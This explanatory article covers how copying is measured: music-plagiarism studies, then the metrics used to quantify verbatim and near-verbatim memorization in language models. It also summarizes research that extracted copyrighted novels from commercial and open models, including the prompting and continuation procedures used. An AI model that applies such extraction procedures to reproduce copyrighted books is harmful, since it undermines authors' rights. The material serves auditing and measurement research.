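Lawsuits are expensive, so the parties tend to settle when the copying is obvious, and claimants tend to drop hopeless cases. The disputes that remain are mostly ones on which two well-advised parties disagreed. The 2023 sample includes one exception, a Japanese dispute in which the melodies of the two choruses were 100% identical and the publisher apologized publicly and fired the songwriter. A case like that normally ends in a private payment and never enters a database.

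Litigated songs make the test harder than ordinary use. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues also gave their listeners pairs that matched the defendant's song with a random claimant's song from another case. Listeners were right about 58% of the disputed pairs and almost all of the random ones, so the same listeners would score about 79% on a test with equal numbers of each. Accuracy therefore depends on the mixture of cases as much as on the method. For the same reason, a 50% false positive rate on litigated songs is weak evidence of the rate on songs that nobody has ever thought alike.

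Verdicts also depend on things that no similarity score can measure. Ronald Selle's song and "How Deep Is Your Love" have a percent melodic identity of 63%, higher than most of the infringing pairs, but Selle lost because he couldn't show that the Bee Gees had heard his song. When a program is scored against verdicts, flagging this pair counts as an error even though the melodies are similar.

The opposite happened with *Repp v. Webber*, a claim over the title song of *The Phantom of the Opera*. Listeners who heard only the melodies rated their similarity 4.35 out of 5, the same as the Japanese pair with identical choruses. Their percent melodic identity was just 45%, below the threshold. According to Yuan and colleagues, the composer Andrew Lloyd Webber won because he was very unlikely to have known the older song. The algorithm's result therefore counted as correct even though it missed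 a similarity that listeners heard clearly.

In other cases, the two works shared material that nobody owns. A commercial for the drug Celebrex used nearly the same drum pattern as an older track, and the judge dismissed the claim because the pattern was common. The 2023 study mostly left out disputes that centered on whether the shared material was protectable, and Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* questions that choice. Because of this omission, the study provides little evidence of how well a score discounts common material.

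Verdicts can also be wrong, or can change. A study would have had to label "Dark Horse" infringing in 2019 and not infringing after the judge overturned the jury in 2020. The sample counts "Blurred Lines" as infringing, although its most disputed phrase shares 45% of its notes with Gaye's, and two random melodies from the same scales would be that similar about one time in five. Courts elsewhere are not obviously more consistent. Huber, Müllensiefen and Kopiez, in *Von der „armseligen Allerweltsfloskel“ zur „schöpferischen Eigenart“*, reviewed German plagiarism rulings from 1966 to 2020 and called the outcomes relatively arbitrary, since no objective standard exists. According to Lu and colleagues, the German study found that judges gave melody priority but always combined it with something else, usually rhythm, which percent melodic identity ignores.

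Adding cases would narrow the confidence intervals but would not fix these problems. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) adds that court-based test sets are necessarily small. Of 301 cases in the main public database in October 2021, only 40 had both a final decision and recordings of the two works.

### Asking listeners instead

Listeners can judge any two songs, including ones that never led to a lawsuit, without being told whether one songwriter had heard the other's song. But their judgments depend heavily on what they hear. Percent melodic identity had a correlation of 0.77 with the 2023 listeners' similarity ratings when they heard only the melodies (about 59% of the variation in ratings), and 0.41 when they heard the recordings (17%). Musly's scores had almost no correlation with either set of ratings.

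The legal scholar Jamie Lund showed this effect in 2011 with melodies from two lawsuits, as Yuan and colleagues recount. Lund kept the melodies the same but changed the tempo, key and instruments, and listeners reached very different conclusions about infringement. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" may be an example from a real dispute. A judge found that Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine", and the two melodies share 58% of their notes, but only a quarter of the 2020 listeners who heard the recordings thought Harrison's song infringed.

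The listeners' backgrounds also matter. In the 2023 study, they were instructed to consider only aspects of a song that are not "common or ordinary to the genre", which requires knowing the genre. Of the 28 people who heard the recordings, 26 were native Chinese speakers and 21 had less than two years of musical experience, while 30 of the 40 cases were American. They may have judged likeness well but had a poor sense of what is ordinary in a genre such as funk. Musicians and non-musicians scored about the same, but the study had too few musicians to show whether training helps.

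Researchers can test similarity without asking for a legal opinion. *The perception of similarity in court cases of melodic plagiarism* describes a memory test that measures how easily people confuse two melodies. People confused the melodies to different degrees in cases with and without infringement. Which similarity measure performs best can depend on whether it is compared with the memory results or the verdicts. A weighted edit distance and a Tversky measure agreed best with the memory results, each with a correlation of about 0.51. The earth mover's distance, which calculates the work needed to rearrange one melody's notes into the other's, agreed best with the verdicts, with an AUC of 0.84.

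Researchers still don't know how much each musical element contributes to a judgment of plagiarism. *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (Hwang and Hwang, 2024, posted online in January 2026) proposes a way to measure this but reports no results. Hwang and Hwang would compose five 30-second piano tracks and change the melody, rhythm and chords of each by 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. Excluding the unaltered and fully altered versions, this gives 62 combinations. Each participant would hear 15 random pairs, say whether each is plagiarized, rate its similarity as a percentage and give a reason.

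The design separates features that occur together in real songs, and using new tracks prevents memories of famous lawsuits from influencing participants. However, if each of the five tracks has all 62 versions, there are 310 pairs, and getting 20 opinions on each would take more than 400 people. Because every track would have the same piano sound, the results would not show how much a singer's voice or a drum sound affects people's judgments.

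### Making the copies yourself

A researcher who makes the copies knows for certain which pairs involve copying, but it is hard to make copies that resemble the ones people argue about. In *An Analysis of Melodic Plagiarism Recognition using Musical Similarity Algorithms*, Schuitemaker (2020) measured the edit distance from a song to its remixes, which are reworked versions of an existing recording, and to other music, and called the best dividing point a "plagiarism boundary". A remix usually keeps much of the original, and an unrelated song keeps none of it. A dispute over eight shared notes falls between the two, where neither group provides evidence about the right threshold.

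*MelodySim*, by Lu and colleagues, has a related problem because it counts every variation of a piece as a copy. Listeners gave these pairs 4.5 out of 7 for melodic similarity, well above the 1.9 for pairs of different songs, but the score also means that many did not hear the "same" melody as very similar. A program can therefore match the researchers' labels and still flag pairs that most listeners would not consider copies.

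Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, produced 994 instrumental parts with their own generator, so the training data was known, and used four programs to search that data for the closest match to each part. Each program flagged its highest-scoring parts, 171 in total across the four. Three listeners then compared each flagged part with the training recording it had been matched to, without knowing which program had flagged it, and sorted the pairs into categories such as "reproduced recording", "unrelated" and "shares only commonplace elements".

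The listeners answered a more concrete question than "does this infringe?", and the team settled disagreements by majority vote. The listeners confirmed 32 of the 171 as memorization. The team's own program, musicDNA, flagged 29 of the 32, along with 30 parts that the listeners rejected. A general-purpose audio program found one of the 32. A rule much like an exact-match rule for text, which required 80% of the coarse audio tokens to match position by position, flagged four parts, all unrelated to the training recordings.

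These results are a fair reason to distrust exact matching in audio, but weaker evidence for musicDNA. The three listeners were members of the team. In 31 of the 32 confirmed cases, the training data contained a second copy of the recording used to prompt the generator, so the likeness could have come from the prompt. None of the cases was a melody copied in a different instrumental sound, which is the kind of copying musicians usually sue over.

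### Validating a score against human labels

An auditor checking a text-similarity score against human labels (people's yes-or-no answers or ratings) can avoid most of these problems through the way they collect the labels.

The labelers need a question they can answer from the two texts alone, such as whether the output follows the wording of the passage apart from small edits. Asking whether the output is plagiarism also brings in law and guesses about where the text came from. Ratings are better than yes-or-no answers, since the 2023 listeners' similarity ratings predicted verdicts better than their votes on infringement did. At least two people should label each pair without seeing its score, and the auditor should report how often they agree. If two careful people agree on only 80% of pairs, a score that matches one person's labels 80% of the time probably can't do better.

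The sample should include outputs that nobody has complained about and no program has flagged. Passages that novelists have complained about are like songs that went to court, because somebody already thought they looked copied. Kim and colleagues' listeners never heard the 823 parts that no program flagged, so musicDNA's recall of 91%, the share of confirmed copies it caught, counts only copies that at least one program found. If 2% of the unheard parts, or about 16, were copies, its recall would be 29 out of 48, or 60%. Finding no copies in 150 randomly chosen unflagged outputs would be enough to put the rate of copies among unflagged outputs below about 2%.

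The pairs without copying should include some that look alike for innocent reasons, such as two news reports of the same event or two recipes for the same dish. Random pairs are so easy to distinguish from copied ones that almost any score will do well on them. It's best to report results for easy and hard pairs separately, because the combined figure depends on how many of each the auditor included.

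The auditor should choose the threshold on one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another. Pairs from the same book should stay in the same set so that the second set is an independent test. The second set also has to be large enough to support the claimed accuracy. The 2020 music study had 4 false flags among 8 innocent cases, which is compatible with an underlying false positive rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. To show that a threshold wrongly flags fewer than 1% of innocent pairs, an auditor needs to test about 300 innocent pairs and get no false flags.

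With text, the auditor sometimes also knows exactly which passages the model trained on. The auditor then doesn't need human labels to decide whether a match could be memorization, so labelers can focus on whether the amount copied matters to a reader.

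## How copied text is counted in model output

People can't carefully label every output a model produces, so auditors use rules that a program can apply. These rules range from exact matching to loose resemblance, and their results for the same pair of passages can differ as sharply as those of the melody formulas.

### Exact match

The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and counts a match only if the model outputs the remaining 50 exactly.

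A 50-token passage fails the exact-match test if even one token is wrong. If a model has memorized a novel but gets one token in 50 wrong at random, only about 36% of its 50-token passages will be exact, because 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. Exact matching also misses many passages in practice. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowing a few edits raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. The test also misses anything shorter than 50 tokens, such as the 25-word chorus in the GEMA case.

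An exact-match rate can be especially misleading when developers use it to check whether a fix has worked. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests a way of suppressing memorized text in Pythia-2.8B, a model with public training data. The share of passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 46.1% to 8.9%, while the share it reproduced only approximately fell from 42.2% to 34.1%. The combined share fell from 88% to 43%, a drop of about half, compared with four-fifths for exact matches alone. Some of the remaining approximate matches may be weak resemblances, since that category required a similarity of only 0.5.

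Exact matching produces few false positives, but it flags text that any good model could predict, such as a numbered list or a standard form. Requiring a closer match doesn't help, because the output is already identical to the training text.

### Looser rules for short passages

Suppose a novel contains this invented sentence of 20 words:

The old ferryman counted his coins twice before he let the last passenger step down into the small rocking boat.

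A model outputs this one, of 19 words:

The old ferryman counted the coins twice before he let the last passenger step into the small rocking boat.

The model changed "his" to "the" and dropped "down". Almost any reader would call this a copy, but the rules give it very different scores.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | | No match |
| Longest common substring | 9/20 | 45% |
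| Shared runs of four words | 9/16 | 56% |
| BLEU | | 71% |
| Edit similarity, in words | 1 − 2/20 | 90% |
| Longest common subsequence | 2 × 18/(20 + 19) | 92% |
| Edit similarity, in characters | 1 − 8/112 | 93% |

**Longest common substring** is the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both texts, here the nine words from "coins" to "step". It misses copies with small changes scattered through them. It also ignores everything outside the longest run, so ten separate copied passages of 40 words score the same as one. It is easily confused with the longest common subsequence, which can skip words and is 18 words long here.

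The denominator matters as much as it does for melodies. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides the longest run by the length of the shorter text. If the model had output only "he let the last passenger", it would score 100% under that rule, but 25% if the denominator were the length of the novel's sentence. The paper's rule flags very short outputs by mistake, because a five-word reply made of a common phrase also scores 100%.

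**Edit similarity** uses the same formula for text as for melodies. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) counts an output as approximately memorized if its similarity is above 0.9, a cut-off borrowed from the developers of Google's Gemini 2.5. The ferryman sentence scores exactly 0.9 when measured in words, so it just misses the cut-off, but it passes when measured in characters. It also passes under a variant in the same paper that counts a substitution as two edits and divides by the combined length of the two texts. That variant always gives the same result as the longest-common-subsequence score in the table.

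Hamming distance, a cruder measure, compares the texts position by position and counts the mismatches. If a model inserts one extra token at the tenth position of a 50-token passage, every later token shifts by one position, and up to 41 positions no longer match. The edit distance is 2, one for the extra token and one for the token pushed past the 50th position.

Like a score for whole songs, edit similarity can miss a copied passage in a long output. A perfect copy of 100 words inside 1,000 scores only 10%. It also flags text that follows a template. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, tested for memorization with edit distance and a score for shared runs of words and characters. Code and parallel documents, which give the same content in two languages, looked more memorized than ordinary text. The paper attributes this to the repetitiveness of code and to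 the fact that translated documents tend to repeat parts of the prompt whether or not the model has memorized them.

**N-gram overlap** counts the short runs of words that two texts share. BLEU, a machine translation metric, combines the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the reference text, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a 20-token continuation as approximately memorized if its BLEU score is at least 0.75. The ferryman sentence scores 0.71, which is below that threshold, but it would have scored 0.86 if the model's only change had been replacing "his" with "the".

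Every edit breaks several overlapping runs of words, so scattered changes lower BLEU more than they lower edit similarity. But, like the pattern counts for melodies, BLEU changes little when passages are reordered, and stock phrases raise it.

Some researchers go further and compare meaning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* matched 100,000 outputs of OLMo 2 13B against the data its developers used to turn it into an assistant. String matching suggested that the outputs contained little useful training data, and the paper argues that such matching captures memorization poorly. That may be right if the concern is whether a model reveals the content of its training data. But a measure of near-verbatim reproduction should give a paraphrase a low score. A meaning-based score would also flag two independent accounts of the same football match.

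### Passages a model almost knows

An auditor can also score, token by token, how close a model came to reproducing a passage. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), count the tokens in a passage's ending that were not the model's top choice. If the ending has n tokens and the model missed k of them, they call the passage k/n-correction. If k is 0, the match is exact.

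They tested 1,000 training passages from each of seven sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and the forum Hacker News, and scored the last 10 tokens of each. Pythia-6.9b, a larger relative of the model above, got all 10 right for 10.5% of the passages. Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% as partially memorized, including 18.7% in which the model missed only one or two tokens. Larger models missed fewer tokens. Code and mathematics passages averaged about three misses, compared with about five for the other sources, and more than 40% of the GitHub passages had none.

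The 18.7% figure shows that an exact-match test puts many near misses in the same category as passages the model has not memorized at all. But "partially memorized" is too strong a label for the 89.5%. Any competent language model predicts many of the tokens in a text it has never seen, and this definition counts a passage even if the model gets nine out of ten tokens wrong. All the passages came from the training data, so the experiment cannot show how many tokens the model would get right in unseen text.

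A rough calculation suggests that many of the passages with one or two missed tokens could occur without memorization. The model missed 3.9 of the 10 tokens on average, so it got about 60% right. If a model with no memory of the passages got each token right 60% of the time, independently, it would miss one or two tokens in 16% of passages, not far below the observed 18.7%. It would get all 10 right only 0.6% of the time, so the 10.5% of passages that matched exactly are harder to explain without memorization, although code is predictable enough to account for some of them. Real tokens vary in difficulty and aren't independent, so only a test on unseen passages could show how much of the 18.7% is memorization.

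A low k also doesn't mean that the model would output nearly the right text. Chen and Shokri give the model the correct text up to each token before checking its next choice, so a mistake doesn't affect later tokens. In their example, Alice's ID number is 123 456 789, and a model that is asked for it answers 000 000 000. Its k is only 2, because it misses only the 1 and the 7 when given the correct preceding digits. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* uses the same method to find candidates but warns that it can overestimate reproduction, so it counts a passage only after the model has written the 20 tokens on its own.

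### Adding up short matches across a book

A whole book needs a different kind of score, because a model rarely reproduces 80,000 words in one unbroken run. One option is to add up the matching pieces, but it is hard to decide how small a piece can be and still count.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, count every run of at least five matching words. They collect 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book, look for matches anywhere in the book, and report the share of the book's words that fall within at least one match. The paper, which prompted Cooper's note about misconceptions, covers 81 books and three models. Its best-known finding is that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

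Most of that coverage comes from very short matches. In the larger of the paper's two sets of tests, with 153 book-model pairs, average coverage was 48.5%.

| Length of the matching run | Share of covered words |
|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% |

Only about 3% of the average book (5.6% of 48.5%) was in runs of 50 words or more. In the smaller set, 89.8% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words.

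Cooper objects that if the individual matches are too short to be evidence of memorization, their total isn't evidence either. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. The method also marks every occurrence of a phrase as covered, so if a book uses "two cups on the table" six times, one match counts six times.

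The prompts are another source of short matches, because each one contained a summary of the excerpt. Liu and colleagues removed any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can still build a match from shorter pieces. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and their decision to go down to the marsh. The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book. None of those words are removed, because the longest run shared with the summary is four words.

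Liu and colleagues offer two answers. First, they found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with its excerpt and the longest match the model produced. This is good evidence about the long matches but not about runs of five to nine words. Second, they scored the books against unrelated books and outputs, and found that the level expected by chance was well below their results. This helps rule out stock phrases as an explanation, but not words that a book's own summary supplied.

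The results show extensive copying of some books under any counting rule. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more. The five-word measure gives 91.9% for *Coraline*, but it makes the gap between such books and the rest look much smaller than it is.

### Near-verbatim recall

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models*, leave out short matches. They didn't know what was in the training data of the models they tested, so they wanted matches long enough to make memorization by far the most plausible explanation. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, has seven steps.

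1. Clean up superficial differences in formatting and split both texts into words at the spaces.
2. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share. Repeat the search in the text before that run and in the text after it, until no matches remain. This produces a list of matching blocks that come in the same order in both texts.
3. Join neighboring blocks if the gap between them is at most 2 words in each text and the two gaps differ in length by at most 1 word.
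4. Discard blocks with fewer than 20 matching words.
5. Join the remaining neighbors if the gap is at most 10 words in each text and the two gaps differ by at most 3 words.
6. Discard blocks with fewer than 100 matching words.
7. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left, without the words in the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

The alignment condition limits how much the gaps may differ in length. If the model replaces eight words of the book with eight of its own, both gaps are eight words long and the blocks join. If it skips the eight words, the gap is eight words in the book and zero in the output, so the blocks stay separate. The condition prevents the program from joining passages that don't correspond, but it also splits a genuine copy that leaves out a clause.

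The program joins blocks twice because a single strict pass would discard real copies that small differences had cut into pieces, while a single lenient pass could chain together chance matches on words like "the" until they looked like a long passage. With two passes, a block has to reach 20 words before the lenient rule can join it to anything.

Suppose a 1,000-word text and a model's output share four blocks of 60, 50, 30 and 40 words. In both texts, the first and second blocks are 1 word apart, and the second and third are 8 words apart. The fourth block is far from the others.

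| Step | Blocks left, in words |
|---|---|
| Find matching blocks | 60, 50, 30, 40 |
| Join across gaps of up to 2 words | 110, 30, 40 |
| Discard blocks under 20 words | 110, 30, 40 |
| Join across gaps of up to 10 words | 140, 40 |
| Discard blocks under 100 words | 140 |

Near-verbatim recall is 140/1,000, or 14%. Counting every matching word would give 180/1,000, or 18%. Forty scattered five-word matches in the rest of the output would raise five-word coverage to 38% but leave near-verbatim recall at 14%.

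Small changes can have large effects near the limits. If the model had skipped the eight words in the second gap instead of replacing them, the 30-word block would not join and recall would be 11%. If the opening block had also been 49 words instead of 60, the first two blocks would total 99 words, one short of the minimum, and recall would be zero despite 169 matching words.

Ahmed and colleagues tried other settings and thought shorter minimum lengths and a wider second gap would also have been reasonable. They chose the strictest combination that still counted copies broken up by punctuation, so their figures are, if anything, too low.

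### One novel, four models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* appeared in the output of four commercial models.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 |

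Most of their experiments on other books still in copyright came out at 10% or less.

Ahmed and colleagues state that the table is not a ranking of the models. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings chosen separately for each model to get as much text as possible. They tested only a few books, mostly ones that another model was known to have memorized. GPT-4.1's matches all come from the first chapter, after which its output stopped, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of whether it has memorized the rest of the book. A fair comparison would require many more books and the same conditions for each model.

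Even without a comparison between models, a recall of 95.8% is overwhelming evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorized nearly all of that novel.

### Length and share of the work

A percentage can make a large amount of copying look small. GPT-4.1's recall for *Harry Potter* was 4.0%, or about 3,200 words. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 1.3%, but that novel is much longer, so this was about 3,700 words. A 2% threshold would flag the *Harry Potter* text but miss the *A Game of Thrones* text, even though more of the latter was copied.

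The share copied also depends on what counts as the work. If a model reproduces a 3,000-word story from a 100,000-word collection, it has reproduced 3% of the book and 100% of the story. An auditor checking for the author's sake would presumably want the second figure.

A fixed minimum length misses copies of short texts. Near-verbatim recall counts only blocks of at least 100 words, so it is always zero for a 60-word poem, even if the model reproduces the poem perfectly. This is a serious limitation for song lyrics, poems and short news items. Lowering the minimum would let in chance matches, so short texts need a separate rule and a separate check of its error rate.

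The total number of matching words doesn't show how they are arranged. A reader who doesn't own the book gets more from one block of 3,700 words, a chapter's worth of text, than from 37 separate blocks of 100 words. In Grok 3's output for *A Game of Thrones*, the longest block was 836 words. Auditors should report the total, the longest block and the share together, since each is easy to misread alone.

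### Order, repetition and formatting

Near-verbatim recall counts only text that comes in the same order as in the book. If a model reproduced a 1,000-word text perfectly but output the second half before the first, the program would match one half and miss the other. Recall would be 50%, but five-word coverage would be 100%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest running the program again on the leftover text to catch such cases.

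Recall counts repeated text once and doesn't fall when the output contains extra material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall for *The Great Gatsby* was 97.5%, but its output repeated long stretches of the novel, so a reader would not have had a clean copy. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also report the number of words in the output that the program didn't match. These can include copied text that was repeated or out of order, and new text that borrows from the book without following its wording. GPT-4.1's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was zero, yet its output included the novel's characters and followed the events of its opening scene. Copyright can protect more than exact wording, so an output with zero recall could still infringe.

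Formatting differences can lower a score even when the words are the same. Ahmed and colleagues' reference copies often mark italics with underscores, which the models' outputs mostly left out, so an italic word would never match. Before comparing the texts, they removed the underscores, straightened curly quotation marks, standardized dashes and ellipses, and put everything in lowercase.

Skipping punctuation standardization affects matching rules differently. Suppose every sixth word on a page of dialogue has a quotation mark attached, and the book uses curly marks while the output uses straight ones. An exact-match test fails on every 50-token passage. Near-verbatim recall joins the matching blocks across the one-word gaps but doesn't count the mismatched words, so an otherwise perfect copy scores 83%.

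Differences in spacing can lower the score more. A program that splits text at the spaces treats "door—and" as one word and "door — and" as three. If the book has the first version and the output has the second, the gap between matching passages is one word in the book and three in the output, which is too wide for the first joining step. If such a dash appeared every 15 words, every block would be shorter than 20 words, and an otherwise perfect copy would score zero unless the auditor had also standardized the spacing.

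Too much normalization makes chance matches more likely. Ahmed and colleagues left most punctuation in place and did not reduce words to their stems. Liu and colleagues stripped punctuation and split contractions, so "don't" became "don" and "t". Under their rule, a match on "I don't think so" counts as five words instead of four.

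## How often a model produces a passage over repeated attempts

A score for copied text describes one output, but language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a page of a novel on one attempt and something unrelated on the next. If an auditor gives a model the start of a long paragraph and gets the rest back word for word, that is strong evidence that the model memorized the paragraph. But the auditor still knows little about how often a user would see it, because a model that produces the paragraph on only 5% of attempts will sometimes do so on the first. A single miss is just as hard to interpret, because a model that produces the paragraph on 95% of attempts will sometimes fail on the first.

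### The chance of at least one match

The auditor needs the paragraph's generation probability, the chance that the model outputs it in one attempt from a given prompt. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate this without generating text, by running the prompt and the true paragraph through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the paragraph's tokens. An auditor of a commercial chatbot usually can't see these probabilities, so they have to make many attempts and count the matches.

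If p is the generation probability, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance of at least one match in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Generation probability | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
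| 10^−21 | 10^−21 | 10^−19 | 10^−18 | 10^−17 |

The bottom row is roughly what to expect for 50 tokens from a book the model has never seen. Lemley and Cooper give a range of 10^−27 to 10^−16 for text from books published after a model's training, such as sequels to books it had trained on. A probability of 10^−21 over 50 tokens is an average of about 38% per token. At a billion attempts a day, it would take about two billion years to have a 50% chance of at least one match. An exact match of 50 distinctive tokens is therefore evidence of memorization even if it took thousands of attempts. The number of attempts matters much more for judging how likely users are to see the passage.

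If a model has a 1% chance of generating a passage on each attempt, an auditor will see one match per 100 attempts on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 attempts. It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An auditor who sees no match in 300 attempts can be fairly confident that the probability is below 1%, but only for that prompt and those settings.

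### What greedy decoding misses

Many researchers avoid the randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The output is then the same every time, so one attempt is enough. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that this method misses a lot of memorized text.

In one example, Hayes and colleagues prompted Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. The next 36 tokens of the passage were each the model's top choice, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the passage. If the model had produced the correct 37th token, every later token in the passage would have been its top choice again. They then calculated the result under top-k sampling, which picks at random from the k most probable tokens at each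 step. With k set to 40, the model produces the entire 50-token ending on 16.2% of attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in six attempts is 65%, yet a greedy test would record the passage as not extracted.

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts would produce its exact ending at least once with a probability of at least p. Their p is the chance of success over all the attempts, so it is different from the generation probability. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts required:

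n ≥ log(1 − required chance of success) / log(1 − generation probability)

The Pythia passage has an even chance of appearing at least once in 4 attempts and a 99.9% chance in 40. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't write tokens from left to right.

On 10,000 Enron emails from the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, top-k sampling would extract 9.04% and 16.07%. The sampling figures overstate what people will see, because they include passages that would take far more attempts than any user would make.

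Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. It always outputs a passage whose tokens are all top choices, but if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, ordinary sampling produces the passage about once in 200 attempts. When Hayes and colleagues counted only passages that were 99.9% certain to appear, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 169 attempts per passage to reach its greedy rate. The choice of method can change which model looks worse. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar-sized model with the same training data, but a lower rate over repeated attempts.

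Allowing so many attempts could produce chance matches, so the team ran the calculation on 10,000 spam emails that Pythia had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts and a required chance of 90%, 0.3% of the spam passages qualified, compared with 4.4% of the Enron ones. Spam differs from office email, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the false positive rate.

They deliberately recommend no values for n and p. A developer might tolerate a model that occasionally produces a stock phrase but not one that produces somebody's phone number once in 10,000 attempts.

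### How much of a book is extractable

Averages over a whole training set don't show how likely a model is to reproduce a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated generation probabilities along the full length of individual books. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, on 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

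Their program takes 100 tokens from the start of a book, uses the first 50 as the prompt and calculates the probability that the model will produce the next 50. It then moves forward 10 characters and repeats, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. A window counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall within the last 50 tokens of at least one window whose probability is above a chosen level.

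| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Defendants cite low figures like 0.6% when they call memorization a rare bug.

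Cooper and colleagues chart results for all 200 books in two models. In those models, most books had coverage below 2% at the 0.1% threshold, but many had more than 10%. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample probably has a larger share of heavily memorized books than Books3 as a whole.

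Coverage measures how much of a book a model has memorized, but it doesn't reliably show how easily someone could read the book from the model's output. Each character falls in the endings of about 20 windows, and coverage uses only the one with the highest probability. A reader trying to extract the book would need half of it to use as prompts. They might also need 1,000 attempts for each 50-token piece, with no way to tell which output was right. Even if the model had a 50% chance of reproducing each piece, it would get ten in a row right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

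Longer prompts make reproduction much more likely. With 200 tokens of *Harry Potter* as the prompt instead of 50, the probability of the next 50 is above 90% almost everywhere in the book. That is why Llama 3.1 70B could write out nearly the whole novel once it had started. Cooper and colleagues gave it a seven-token prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and their program then fed the model its own output, up to 3,000 tokens at a time. The program also supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. They tried a few short prompts and settings before this worked.

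Figures that leave out the prompt length are easy to misread. Lemley and Cooper write that 50-token prompts give a probability above 95% throughout *Harry Potter* and *1984*. In the book study, prompts of that length gave a probability of at least 50% for only 43% of *Harry Potter*.

### Adding up the near matches

The probability of generating the exact text leaves out copies with a changed comma. To include them, an auditor would have to sum the probabilities of every version within, say, five edits of the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* explains why nobody can do this directly. Llama 1's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. For a 50-token passage with at most two tokens replaced, there are 1,225 ways to choose the two positions and about a billion ways to fill them, which gives more than a trillion versions. Five edits,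 including insertions and deletions, allow far more. Nearly all of these versions are nonsense that the model would almost never write, such as a copy with "jazz" in place of "the".

The auditor could instead generate many outputs and measure the share that fall within five edits of the passage. If the model produces a near-verbatim copy 0.1% of the time, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 outputs per passage. These would contain around 100 matches, and chance would typically move that count by about 10 in either direction. Estimating thousands of passages this way would take too much computation to be practical.

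The paper's alternative adapts beam search, a method that follows several promising continuations at once.

1. The program starts from the prompt and keeps the 20 most probable continuations found so far.
2. It extends each of them by its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and again keeps the best 20.
3. It repeats this until the continuations are 50 tokens long, and keeps all 800 candidates from the last step.
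4. It discards those that are more than five edits from the true passage and adds up the exact probabilities of the rest.

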